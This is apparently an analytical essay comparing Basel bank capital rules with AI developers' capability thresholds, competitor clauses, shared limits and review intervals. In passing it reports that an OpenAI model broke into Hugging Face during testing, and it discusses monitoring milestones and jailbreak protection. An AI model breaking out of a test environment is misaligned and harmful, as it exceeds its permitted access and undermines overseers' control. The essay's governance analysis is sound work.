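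Regulators set the floor at 72.5% through bargaining. The American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital 'floor' for remaining Basel rules* (2017) describes almost two years of often tense negotiations. Agence Europe's *Commission submits reform faithful to Basel III agreement* reports that European banks had opposed the floor, although the European Commission cited studies showing that internal models often underestimate risk.

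The floor can also bring back the fault in Basel I. Once the floor determines a bank's requirement, the bank can replace safer loans with riskier ones that have the same standardized weight without changing its requirement. In *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026) applied the full floor to end-2025 figures for the 13 largest international banks in the euro area, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, and found that it would determine risk-weighted assets for 12 of them.

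Esho defends having several measures that bind different banks at different times. That defense is weaker if the same measure nearly always binds. US regulators decided that this had happened with their leverage ratio, and they wanted it to be a backstop again. Since April 2026, the requirement for the largest banks has therefore varied with each bank's importance to the financial system, instead of being a flat 5%.

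### Trial runs and phase-in

Before changing a rule, the Committee publishes a proposal for comment and asks banks to calculate how much capital they would need under it, as it did with the Basel II formula in 2001. If this impact study shows that a small change in the text would have a large effect on some kind of bank, the Committee can still adjust the proposal.

In impact studies, banks have tended to overestimate how much a new rule would raise their minimum capital. In 2017, the median estimate among 29 large international banks was that the final Basel III rules would raise it by about 8%. By the end of 2024, the median was about zero, and the increases of 20% to 50% that some banks had reported were gone. Esho suspects that the estimates fell partly because banks had changed what they owned and partly because they had inflated their first estimates. Supervisors can't tell these explanations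 apart at the time of an impact study, because the study assumes that banks will keep the same assets under the new rule.

The Committee then introduced the floor in steps. Its original timetable ran from 2022 to 2027, and the revised one started a year later because of the pandemic. The bank in the Committee's example would move through the revised timetable like this:

| From January | Floor | Floor for this bank | Risk-weighted assets it must use |
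|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 70 | 76, from its own models |
| 2024 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2025 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2026 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2027 | 70% | 98 | 98, or 95 with a temporary cap |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

During the transition, supervisors can cap the increase at 25% of the figure from the bank's models. This bank's capital requirement barely rises in the first two years, and the bank has five years to earn or raise the extra capital. Its depositors don't have the full protection of that capital until the five years are over.

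### Where the 2017 rules stand

Few countries have kept to that timetable. At the beginning of December 2026, the floor stood as follows:

| Place | Floor now | Full 72.5% |
|---|---|---|
| China | 72.5% | Since January 2024 |
| Canada | 67.5%, paused | No date |
| Japan | 60% | March 2029 |
| EU | 55% | 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032 |
| UK | Starts in January 2027 | 2030 |
| US | None | None proposed |

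Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) notes that the part on internal models for trading risk will start in 2028, a year after the rest. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that Barclays faces an increase in risk-weighted assets that could erode relief it gets elsewhere, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice.

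In July 2023, US regulators proposed rules that included the 72.5% floor. Their March 2026 package, which *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (Simpson Thacher, 2026) calls a second full attempt, would drop the floor. It would also stop banks from using internal models for loans and for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures, leaving much less for a floor to limit. Regulators asked more than 200 questions in a consultation that ran until June 18 (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed should vote on the final rules this month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The rules would take effect two quarters after adoption.

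The expected effect on capital requirements has also changed direction. The Fed estimated that the 2023 proposal would raise them by 16% and that a 2024 revision would raise them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). It estimates that the 2026 package would lower them by 4.8% for the largest banks, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The estimates cover different groups of banks and somewhat different rules, but the change is too large for those differences to explain fully. The recalibration began as a way to stop banks from understating risk, but it could reduce the capital that U.S. banks must hold.

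Delay in one country also encourages delay in others. Canada paused its floor to consider other countries' timetables, much as Anthropic made its strictest safeguards depend on what other developers do.

### What AI thresholds could borrow

AI rules could use a crude measure, as the output floor does, to limit how much a developer can gain from a finer one. Capability tests are the finer measure, and training compute is the obvious crude one. A regulator could require outside testing and basic protection against theft for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the developer's own tests put it far below every capability threshold. Good test results could still reduce the developer's other duties.

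A floor based on compute alone could miss a dangerous model, since distilled models can fall well below it. A regulator could add a second trigger for any model clearly more capable than those already assessed, much as Anthropic did with its sabotage reports. The two triggers have different weaknesses, so a developer would find it harder to avoid both. If every new model set off these crude triggers, though, they would have become the main rule, and the regulator would need to decide whether it wanted that.

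Trial runs would be easier for AI than for banking. A developer that wants to replace a threshold could apply the draft to its last several models and publish which ones would have crossed it, what safeguards they would have needed and what those would have cost. Readers could then see whether any model that crossed the old threshold would have stayed below the new one. Given how banks' estimates turned out, a regulator should ask for the cost again a year after the change.

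The Basel Committee's pace would be far too slow for AI thresholds. The Committee agreed on the output floor in December 2017, and the EU began to apply it in January 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, one that required 10^25 operations at the start of a seven-year delay would require about 4.6 × 10^21 by the end.

There is a case for some patience. Esho warns that countries will struggle to adopt the standards in full if the Committee keeps changing them, and that some parts are too new to judge. Banks also began adjusting long before the floor applied, so the seven years weren't entirely wasted. An AI developer may also respond early to an announced rule, but a model released before the rule takes effect will already be in use.

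Automatic adjustment is faster where people agree on what to adjust for. Bowman says some of the Fed's fixed-dollar thresholds have not changed in four decades, and the Fed is preparing a proposal to index them every five years. At 3% inflation, prices more than triple in 40 years, so an unchanged threshold gradually covers banks that would once have been too small to reach it. Price indexes are well established, whereas estimates of how quickly algorithms reduce the need for compute vary too widely to support a similar formula.

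### Limits of the comparison

AI developers have nothing like banks' decades of records of bad loans, but even banks lack data about some risks. In the Committee's 2013 exercise, banks disagreed most about the risk of loans to governments, which rarely default, and least about loans to companies. Data on AI-assisted biological attacks is similarly scarce. For some assets with few defaults, the 2017 rules stopped banks from using their most advanced models and made them use more of the supervisors' figures. That precedent counts against letting developers set thresholds from their own estimates of risk. But AI regulators would have to create an equivalent of the standard risk weights that bank supervisors already had.

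The small number of frontier developers makes comparisons between them weaker. With 32 banks, the Committee could see what range most of them fell in and which were outliers. If three AI companies disagree about a model, nobody can tell which is the outlier, and if they agree, they may share a mistake. But the dozen companies with safety frameworks could agree on a change much faster than the authorities of many countries can rewrite the rules for thousands of banks.

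Capital is also an unusually convenient safeguard. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss from any cause, and a bank with 90% of the capital it needs has most of the protection. AI safeguards are specific to a danger, so a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to stop a spy from stealing the model. Many also don't protect in proportion to how much of the work is finished. A developer that has completed 72.5% of its security program may have left open the one route an attacker needs. A regulator could instead phase in a rule by limiting the model to vetted customers at first, while the developer finishes the safeguards.

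Lending changes slowly enough for old data to remain useful. A home loan made this year is much like one made five years ago, whereas frontier models are replaced within months. OpenAI published its current definition of Critical in April 2025, and Astra met it less than 17 months later. By comparison, the output floor rises from 50% to 55% in the first 17 months of the Committee's timetable.

Bank supervisors have also learned mainly from failures. The losses of 2007–2009 exposed weaknesses in banks' internal models, but governments were still able to rescue the financial system and rewrite the rules. The worst AI harms might not leave a chance to recover and revise the rules, so developers and regulators have to recalibrate thresholds using forecasts and near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. This evidence is easier to dispute than a bankruptcy.

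The law also requires banks to comply with the output floor once their country has adopted it, even if it becomes expensive. AI developers can remove a threshold from a voluntary framework, and even the laws in California and the EU leave them to write most of their own capability thresholds.

It is too early to treat banking as a success that AI can simply copy. Esho cites evaluations in which the Committee found that Basel III made banks more resilient, with no considerable evidence that it harmed lending. But the Committee was judging its own work, and it published the evaluations in 2021 and 2022, before the output floor had taken effect anywhere. It is still unknown whether the floor makes bank failures less likely.

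## Thresholds that loosen when pressure rises

A threshold can become stricter or looser without deliberate recalibration if its formula or conditions depend on something that changes. Economists call a rule procyclical if it loosens while danger builds up and tightens after the harm has occurred. Bank capital rules have this fault, and supervisors have tried several remedies. Some AI frameworks have a similar fault, because they let a developer do less on safety when its competitors do less.

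### Why the capital formula tightens in a recession

The company loan in the earlier example has a 1% chance of default, and the bank would lose 45% of the loan after a default. The Basel formula requires capital of about 5.9% of the loan, before the adjustment for the loan's length. If a recession raises the chance of default to 2%, the requirement rises to about 7.7% under the same rule.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of such loans and $65 million of capital. In the recession, 2% of the loans default and the bank loses 45% of each, or $9 million. The interest it charges covers only the $4.5 million it expected to lose.

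| | Ordinary year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 1% | 2% |
| Capital required | $59 million | $77 million |
| Capital the bank has | $65 million | $60.5 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | $6 million surplus | $16 million shortfall |

The bank can try to sell new shares when few investors want them, or cut its lending by about a fifth. If most banks cut lending, sound companies can't renew their loans and some fail, which raises the chance of default again.

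The same formula loosens the requirement in a boom. If few borrowers default for several years and the bank lowers its estimate of the chance of default to 0.5%, the requirement drops to 4.2%. The same $65 million would then support $1.56 billion of loans, up from $1.1 billion when the estimate was 1%. The bank could therefore expand its lending most while borrowers were taking on debts they would later be unable to repay.

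One remedy is to rate borrowers on their average risk over an economic cycle. If the chance of default is 1% in four years out of five and 2% in the fifth, the average is 1.2% and the requirement stays at 6.3%. That is a little more than the bank would need in a good year and much less than it would need in a bad one. But somebody has to decide whether a rise in defaults is a passing recession or a lasting change, and a bank short of capital will prefer to call it passing. Averaged estimates are also harder to backtest, because they are expected to differ from the actual default rate in most years.

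### The countercyclical buffer

Basel III added a second remedy in 2010, the countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities require banks to hold this extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, in a boom and release the requirement in a downturn. Banks usually get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank whose capital falls short of the full buffer can keep operating, but supervisors limit its dividends and bonuses.

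The Basel Committee gave authorities a guide for setting the buffer. They take total lending to households and companies as a percentage of GDP and subtract its long-run trend. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap, and between gaps of 2 and 10 percentage points the guide is

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and stays at 2.5% when the gap is above 10. If lending is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. The bank in the earlier example, which has $150 million of risk-weighted assets, would need $1.9 million on top of its $12 million minimum.

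The economists Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected in 2011 that this guide could itself be procyclical. They found that the gap tended to be high when growth was low. For example, if GDP falls by 5% and lending doesn't change, the ratio of lending to GDP rises from 160% to 168%. With the trend at 154%, the gap widens to 14 points, and the guide sets the buffer at its maximum in the middle of a recession.

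The trend is also a problem because it includes past booms. After a large boom, it stays high for years and hides a new build-up. Britain raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 although the guide still pointed to zero. The Committee had always told authorities to treat the guide as a starting point and to use other evidence, especially when deciding whether to release the buffer.

The pandemic was the buffer's first big test. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. The United States, like many other countries, had nothing to release because its rate had never been above zero. It's hard to tell how much the releases helped, because governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting incomes.

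No credit boom preceded the pandemic, so even a perfect reading of the gap would have left banks without a buffer. Several authorities have therefore adopted a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold a buffer in ordinary times, not only when there are signs of a boom. Britain chose 2% and reached it in July 2023. The Basel Committee has supported the idea since 2022 but leaves the choice to each country.

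### Competition and the clauses that depend on it

The pressure on AI developers comes from competition rather than a credit cycle, and it is greatest when several companies approach a dangerous capability at about the same time. Each company then has the most to lose by waiting, and the total danger is growing fastest. A threshold that depends on what competitors do can loosen at exactly this point.

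OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

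These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public acknowledgment. But the last one ties OpenAI's minimum to the conduct of its least careful competitor. If that competitor has no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very few. The condition also fits badly with what OpenAI's leaders now say. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have both said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

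Anthropic's policy has had a competitor clause since 2023, and it has grown with each major version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its history. The original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

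Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made the dependence on competitors explicit. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles cutting the neutral rate of a bank's capital buffer from positive to zero. Either buffer can reach the same level in theory, but one that starts at zero gives no protection unless regulators raise it in time.

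Some of the new commitments do not depend on competitors. For instance, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Another commitment has the opposite effect to OpenAI's clause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this. The commitment can only raise standards, but the cost condition means Anthropic does not have to match expensive safeguards, which companies in a race are most likely to drop.

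### Marginal risk in a field that grows riskier

Competitor clauses usually judge a model only by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. This seems sensible, because if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a filter on a second, equally capable model may protect nobody.

The earlier attack example shows what happens when a threshold uses this standard. Twenty groups a year each have a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and the threshold allows a model to add at most 0.01 expected attacks a year. A developer's model would triple each group's chance if released without safeguards. The example assumes that attackers use the best model they can get and gain nothing from using two.

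| Uplift from the best unprotected rival model | Attacks a year without the developer's model | Attacks a year with it | Marginal risk | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 times | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2.5 times | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | No |
| 3 times | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | No |

The developer's model and its test results are the same in every row. The model needs safeguards when the world is relatively safe but stops needing them once the expected number of attacks has more than doubled. A fixed standard that compared the total with the original 0.02 would require safeguards in all four rows.

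Once both unprotected models are available, as in the last row, each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the other. Each model's marginal risk is zero, but together they add 0.04 attacks a year. Neither company has a reason under its own framework to act first, and a government that added up their reported risks would get a total of zero.

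Marginal risk is still useful for judging whether a costly filter would prevent any harm, and ignoring it could waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. It becomes a problem when developers use it alone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The assumption that attackers will switch freely between models may also be wrong, since a rival's model may be harder to find or run, or its developer may soon fix it.

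### Anthropic's case for conditional commitments

Anthropic uses a collective-action argument to justify tying its strictest safeguards to other developers. It argues that everyone would be safer if all developers took a precaution, but that a developer taking it alone would bear the burden and gain little safety. Events since February have tested some of the argument's premises.

The claim that catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers is largely true, since a careful company can't prevent a careless one from releasing a dangerous model. But some risks depend mainly on one developer. For example, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, and better containment at OpenAI would have helped regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

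Anthropic also argues that the evidence is too ambiguous to convince other developers. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade companies and governments to act together. Instead, it adopted safeguards because it could not rule out danger, which gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, thinks a company that paused while the danger was this uncertain would look alarmist and could make later warnings less credible.

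The Hugging Face break-in changed that to some extent. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, named it as one of two reasons why companies had to improve their models more slowly. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so within seven months Anthropic had gone from finding the evidence too weak to finding it strong enough. This is also the procyclical pattern, because the case for caution became persuasive only after something had gone wrong. The next event to settle an ambiguity may do far more damage.

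Another premise is that governments were unlikely to step in. In February, Anthropic described the federal government as more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Williams and Freund replied that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in each company, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. The White House has also endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators. The political premise is therefore weaker than when Anthropic used it to justify the change.

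The argument depends most on what would happen to a developer that stopped alone. Anthropic expects that such a developer would fall behind, lose its ability to do useful safety research and leave less responsible companies in the lead. Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down much because of a policy like this one.

OpenAI provided a partial test in the summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later said that the pause, which it dates to September, had seriously hurt its competitive position. But it released Astra on September 3, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was soon so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A leading developer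 can evidently slow down for some weeks without losing its customers. But safeguards against the most capable states might take years, and a pause of that length could well have the effect Anthropic fears.

Anthropic's other justification is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, so it had a reason not to. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He would rather let the company report high risk openly than keep a rule that rewards it for low estimates.

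He is right about the incentive, but every threshold that triggers a costly action creates it. Banks had the same reason to underestimate the risk of their loans. Supervisors kept the requirement, but sent in inspectors and set a minimum for the results. Anthropic had less choice, because no supervisor could inspect its estimates and its plan for outside review covers only some cases. Still, his argument supports independent validation at least as well as it supports dropping the pause.

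### The reaction to version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in return. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

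They value what Anthropic added in return. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally and explaining why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat them as binding. Karnofsky expects the company to do more work toward ambitious but achievable goals than toward standards nobody knew how to meet. His example is protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which improved because the old policy set a demanding target that proved achievable.

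Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression but points out that the escape clause was always there. The loss of trust matters for any later commitment, including those that don't depend on competitors. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They think a report that risk is unacceptably high, followed by a release, would cause much less alarm than a pause.

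In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but raises a broader objection by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company gains from a limit that keeps others behind it, while a company that is catching up gains from having no limit, so the sincerity of either doesn't settle where the limit should be.

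Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore doesn't think the race is a standard coordination problem, in which every company would stop if it knew the others would. If he's right, better communication won't be enough to get all developers to agree on limits, and at least some of them would have to be compelled.

### Approval by the board

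Anthropic has one safeguard against abuse of the marginal-risk standard. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must approve the risk report. This makes it harder for a team facing a launch deadline to grant itself an exception.

But the directors are responsible for the same company and face the same competitors. In a race, they may hear a good argument for an exception every few months and accept each one. Approval would be a stronger check if the company also had to publish three figures each time: the model's risk on its own, its marginal risk, and the total risk from all available models. Readers could then see the trap of two unprotected models, because both reports would show a marginal risk of zero beside a total that had tripled. Anthropic's reports already assess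 overall and marginal risk, though not as figures.

Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, under which the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This rule has no competitor clause to interpret, and it would also cover decisions that a company had justified on other grounds.

### Buffers for the whole sector

A proposal from July 2026 would go further and copy the countercyclical buffer for AI that companies use internally for research and production. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically require stronger safeguards. Three measures would determine how strict the controls should be: effective compute at risk, the cumulative hours people had spent attacking the system to find its weaknesses, and a score for how robustly the system was aligned. Developers would also report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse,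 which would pass the reports to groups of specialists able to respond.

That does the opposite of a competitor clause. When the whole field speeds up, every developer's requirements rise, and no company can lower its own by citing what another is doing. It would also address a build-up of risk that separate reviews of each model might miss.

The credit-to-GDP guide, however, suggests that the automatic part of the proposal could go wrong. Economists had decades of lending data from many countries, yet following their formula could still mean raising capital requirements in a recession. Nobody has comparable data for an alignment score. Hours of testing measure effort, so a developer could increase the total by repeating easy attacks. The proposal includes remedies for seven ways it might fail and a plan to test it through exercises, which would be a sensible start. Until those tests are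 done, a positive neutral rate would be safer than a formula. In AI, this would mean a fixed set of protections for every frontier model at all times, to which the three measures could add more.

Safeguards also differ from capital because lowering a bank's capital requirement in a crisis lets the bank use its buffer to absorb losses, while switching off a filter absorbs none. Developers can still borrow the idea of building up protection before it is needed. A developer that finishes its next level of security a year early won't have to ask for an exception when a competitor catches up.

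### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Developers would have much less need for competitor clauses if they all had the same threshold. OpenAI has moved toward this idea. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements to make collective action easier. On November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

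The proposal *People must remain in control of the future* has two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. The limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they progress past "successive capability thresholds". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. That is a better reason to loosen a threshold than a competitor's carelessness, because the danger would have fallen.

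The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models, and published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The scores are logarithms, and lower is better. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If they are natural logarithms per token (a word or piece of a word), the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to at least 45%.

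Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects gains from better algorithms. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

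A limit on a model's score per token would apply unevenly to companies that split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 800. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports 0.80, and one that splits it into 1,200 reports 0.67. Only the second would have fallen below a limit of 0.70. Developers could fix this by dividing the total score by the number of characters instead and using the same unpublished text. They would still need other tests for abilities that come from later training, which Pachocki allows for by basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

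The larger gaps are that OpenAI doesn't give the first limit, say who would check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on tying progress to a monitoring milestone, because a developer could fail to reach the milestone, but it is fair to a threshold that has no number yet. The companies might negotiate the first number just as their next models approach it.

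Bank supervisors faced a similar weakness in the countercyclical buffer, since banks could have avoided a strict country's rate by lending from abroad. The Basel rules therefore apply the rate of the country where the borrower is. If Sweden requires 2%, a German bank must hold that buffer against its loans to Swedish companies. For AI, governments could apply a shared threshold to every model sold in their markets, wherever the developer is based. Amodei notes that some agreements between developers on the pace of development raise legal difficulties, so these would need government support anyway.

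Developers would also have to agree beforehand on what happens when one of them crosses the shared threshold without the safeguards. If the others are then allowed to do the same, the agreement contains the same competitor clause as OpenAI's framework, and one company's violation frees all the others from the threshold.

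## When to review a threshold

A flawed threshold stays in force until somebody reviews it, so a framework needs a rule for when to do that. The rule can require a review at a set time, such as every April, or after an event, such as an accident. It can also require one when measurements show a trend, such as a test score that has doubled since the last review.

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, and they review the threshold to find out whether it is still set at the right level. These checks are separate, so a developer could test every model on schedule for years against a threshold that is out of date.

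### Dates, events and trends

A fixed date is the easiest trigger for a review to enforce, because nobody has to notice a problem or admit to one. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document, and possibly update it, at least once a year. But a fixed date doesn't come any sooner when models improve faster.

Events can bring a review forward. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reevaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company updates its report on an individual model if, for example, a serious incident or further training undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. But an event can't trigger a review or an update until somebody notices it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

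A trend can trigger a review before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer could similarly review the threshold itself, for instance once models pass half of the tests meant to rule out that they have crossed it. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses trends more loosely, in that the company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. This gives engineers more time, but it doesn't require the company to review the threshold.

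### Review intervals in AI and banking

The intervals in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follow those in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. Banking has a wider range.

| Rule | What the review covers | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The framework, including its thresholds | 12 months |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The framework | 12 months |
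| The same | Whether to update reports on its most capable models | 6 months |
| Anthropic's policy | The risks from its models | 6 months |
| EU code of practice | A developer's framework | 12 months |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's framework | 12 months |
| Basel rules on internal models | A bank's estimates of defaults and losses | 12 months |
| Countercyclical buffer in Europe | The buffer rate | 3 months |
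| Basel method for ranking global banks | The method, as the Committee first planned | 3 years |

The last row concerns a ranking of the largest international banks by how much damage their failure would do. Banks near the top must hold extra capital.

Bank supervisors review the fastest-changing things most often. A lending boom can build up within a couple of years, so European authorities reconsider the buffer every quarter. If the credit-to-GDP gap widens by 4 percentage points a year, it takes two years to cross the guide's range of 2 to 10 points, which gives the authorities eight chances to act.

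AI frameworks don't make this distinction. OpenAI reviews its biological and cyber thresholds on the same yearly schedule, although one capability may be advancing much faster than the other. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A yearly review held at a random time would have had only a 50% chance of falling within those six months.

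The six-month check on model reports also has exceptions. OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The exception for an upcoming release avoids duplicate work, since the new model will get its own report. But customers may keep using the old model for months, and new tools can make it more capable than it was when OpenAI tested it.

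### What an interval costs

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then over a review interval of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T ÷ d)

With a yearly review and a doubling every four months, growth between reviews is a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8. Four months is roughly the doubling time that METR measured in 2024 and 2025 for the length of software tasks that leading models could complete. Its data going back to 2019 gave about seven months. If METR's estimate that progress has since doubled in speed applies to task length, the doubling time is now about two months.

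| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

At the current pace, a developer would have to review its thresholds every six months to allow no more growth between reviews than a yearly review did in 2025. This estimate is uncertain. METR's plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which would mean 15-fold to 512-fold growth in a year.

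These figures only show how far models may have advanced beyond those the reviewers had in mind, not how much more dangerous they have become. A model that can complete a two-hour task may be barely more dangerous than one limited to an hour, while a much smaller gain could let a model finish an attack. The figures also give the worst case. A threshold that goes stale at a random time will wait an average of half an interval for its next review, which is six months under a yearly schedule.

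A developer can turn the formula around to find how long an interval its safety margin allows. If the margin is m-fold and the safeguards take s months to put in place, the longest safe interval is

T = d × log₂(m) − s

OpenAI took 25 days, or about 0.8 months, to go from its first warning about Astra to judging that the model's safeguards were sufficient. If s is 0.8 months and m is 6, the margin in Anthropic's first policy, the longest interval between reviews is 4 × 2.58 − 0.8 ≈ 9.5 months with a doubling every four months, and about 4.4 months with a doubling every two. At the faster pace, a developer that wanted to keep a yearly review would need a margin of about 85-fold, which would probably put many harmless models over the threshold.

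The result for s is optimistic because OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a sixfold margin is too small at either pace, however often the developer holds reviews, so the developer has to start building it before any model comes near the threshold.

### Why Anthropic doubled its testing interval

The formula favors short intervals because it leaves out the quality of the tests. Test quality was Anthropic's main concern when it lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024.

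In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic said that it had missed its last deadline by three days and that the extra time had improved the tests by letting its teams draw out more of the model's abilities. It feared that keeping the three-month interval would lead to rushed work. Some tests in that round had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that these omissions had led it to seriously underestimate the model's abilities.

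A rushed test and a late test can both miss a dangerous capability, so the two errors can be roughly compared. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year, so three extra months allowed growth of 35^(1/4), or about 2.4-fold. The longer interval was justified if more careful testing raised the measured capability by more than that. Better preparation can have an effect of about this size, as when an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on one task. The comparison is loose because task scores and effective compute are measured in different units, but it suggests that Anthropic's choice was defensible at the time.

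The three extra months are harder to defend at today's speed. If the pace has doubled, they allow 5.9-fold growth, and better prompting will rarely make up for that. Anthropic has since partly reversed the change, with a risk report every three to six months. In May 2026, it also refined its rules for updating its assessment of an individual model between reports.

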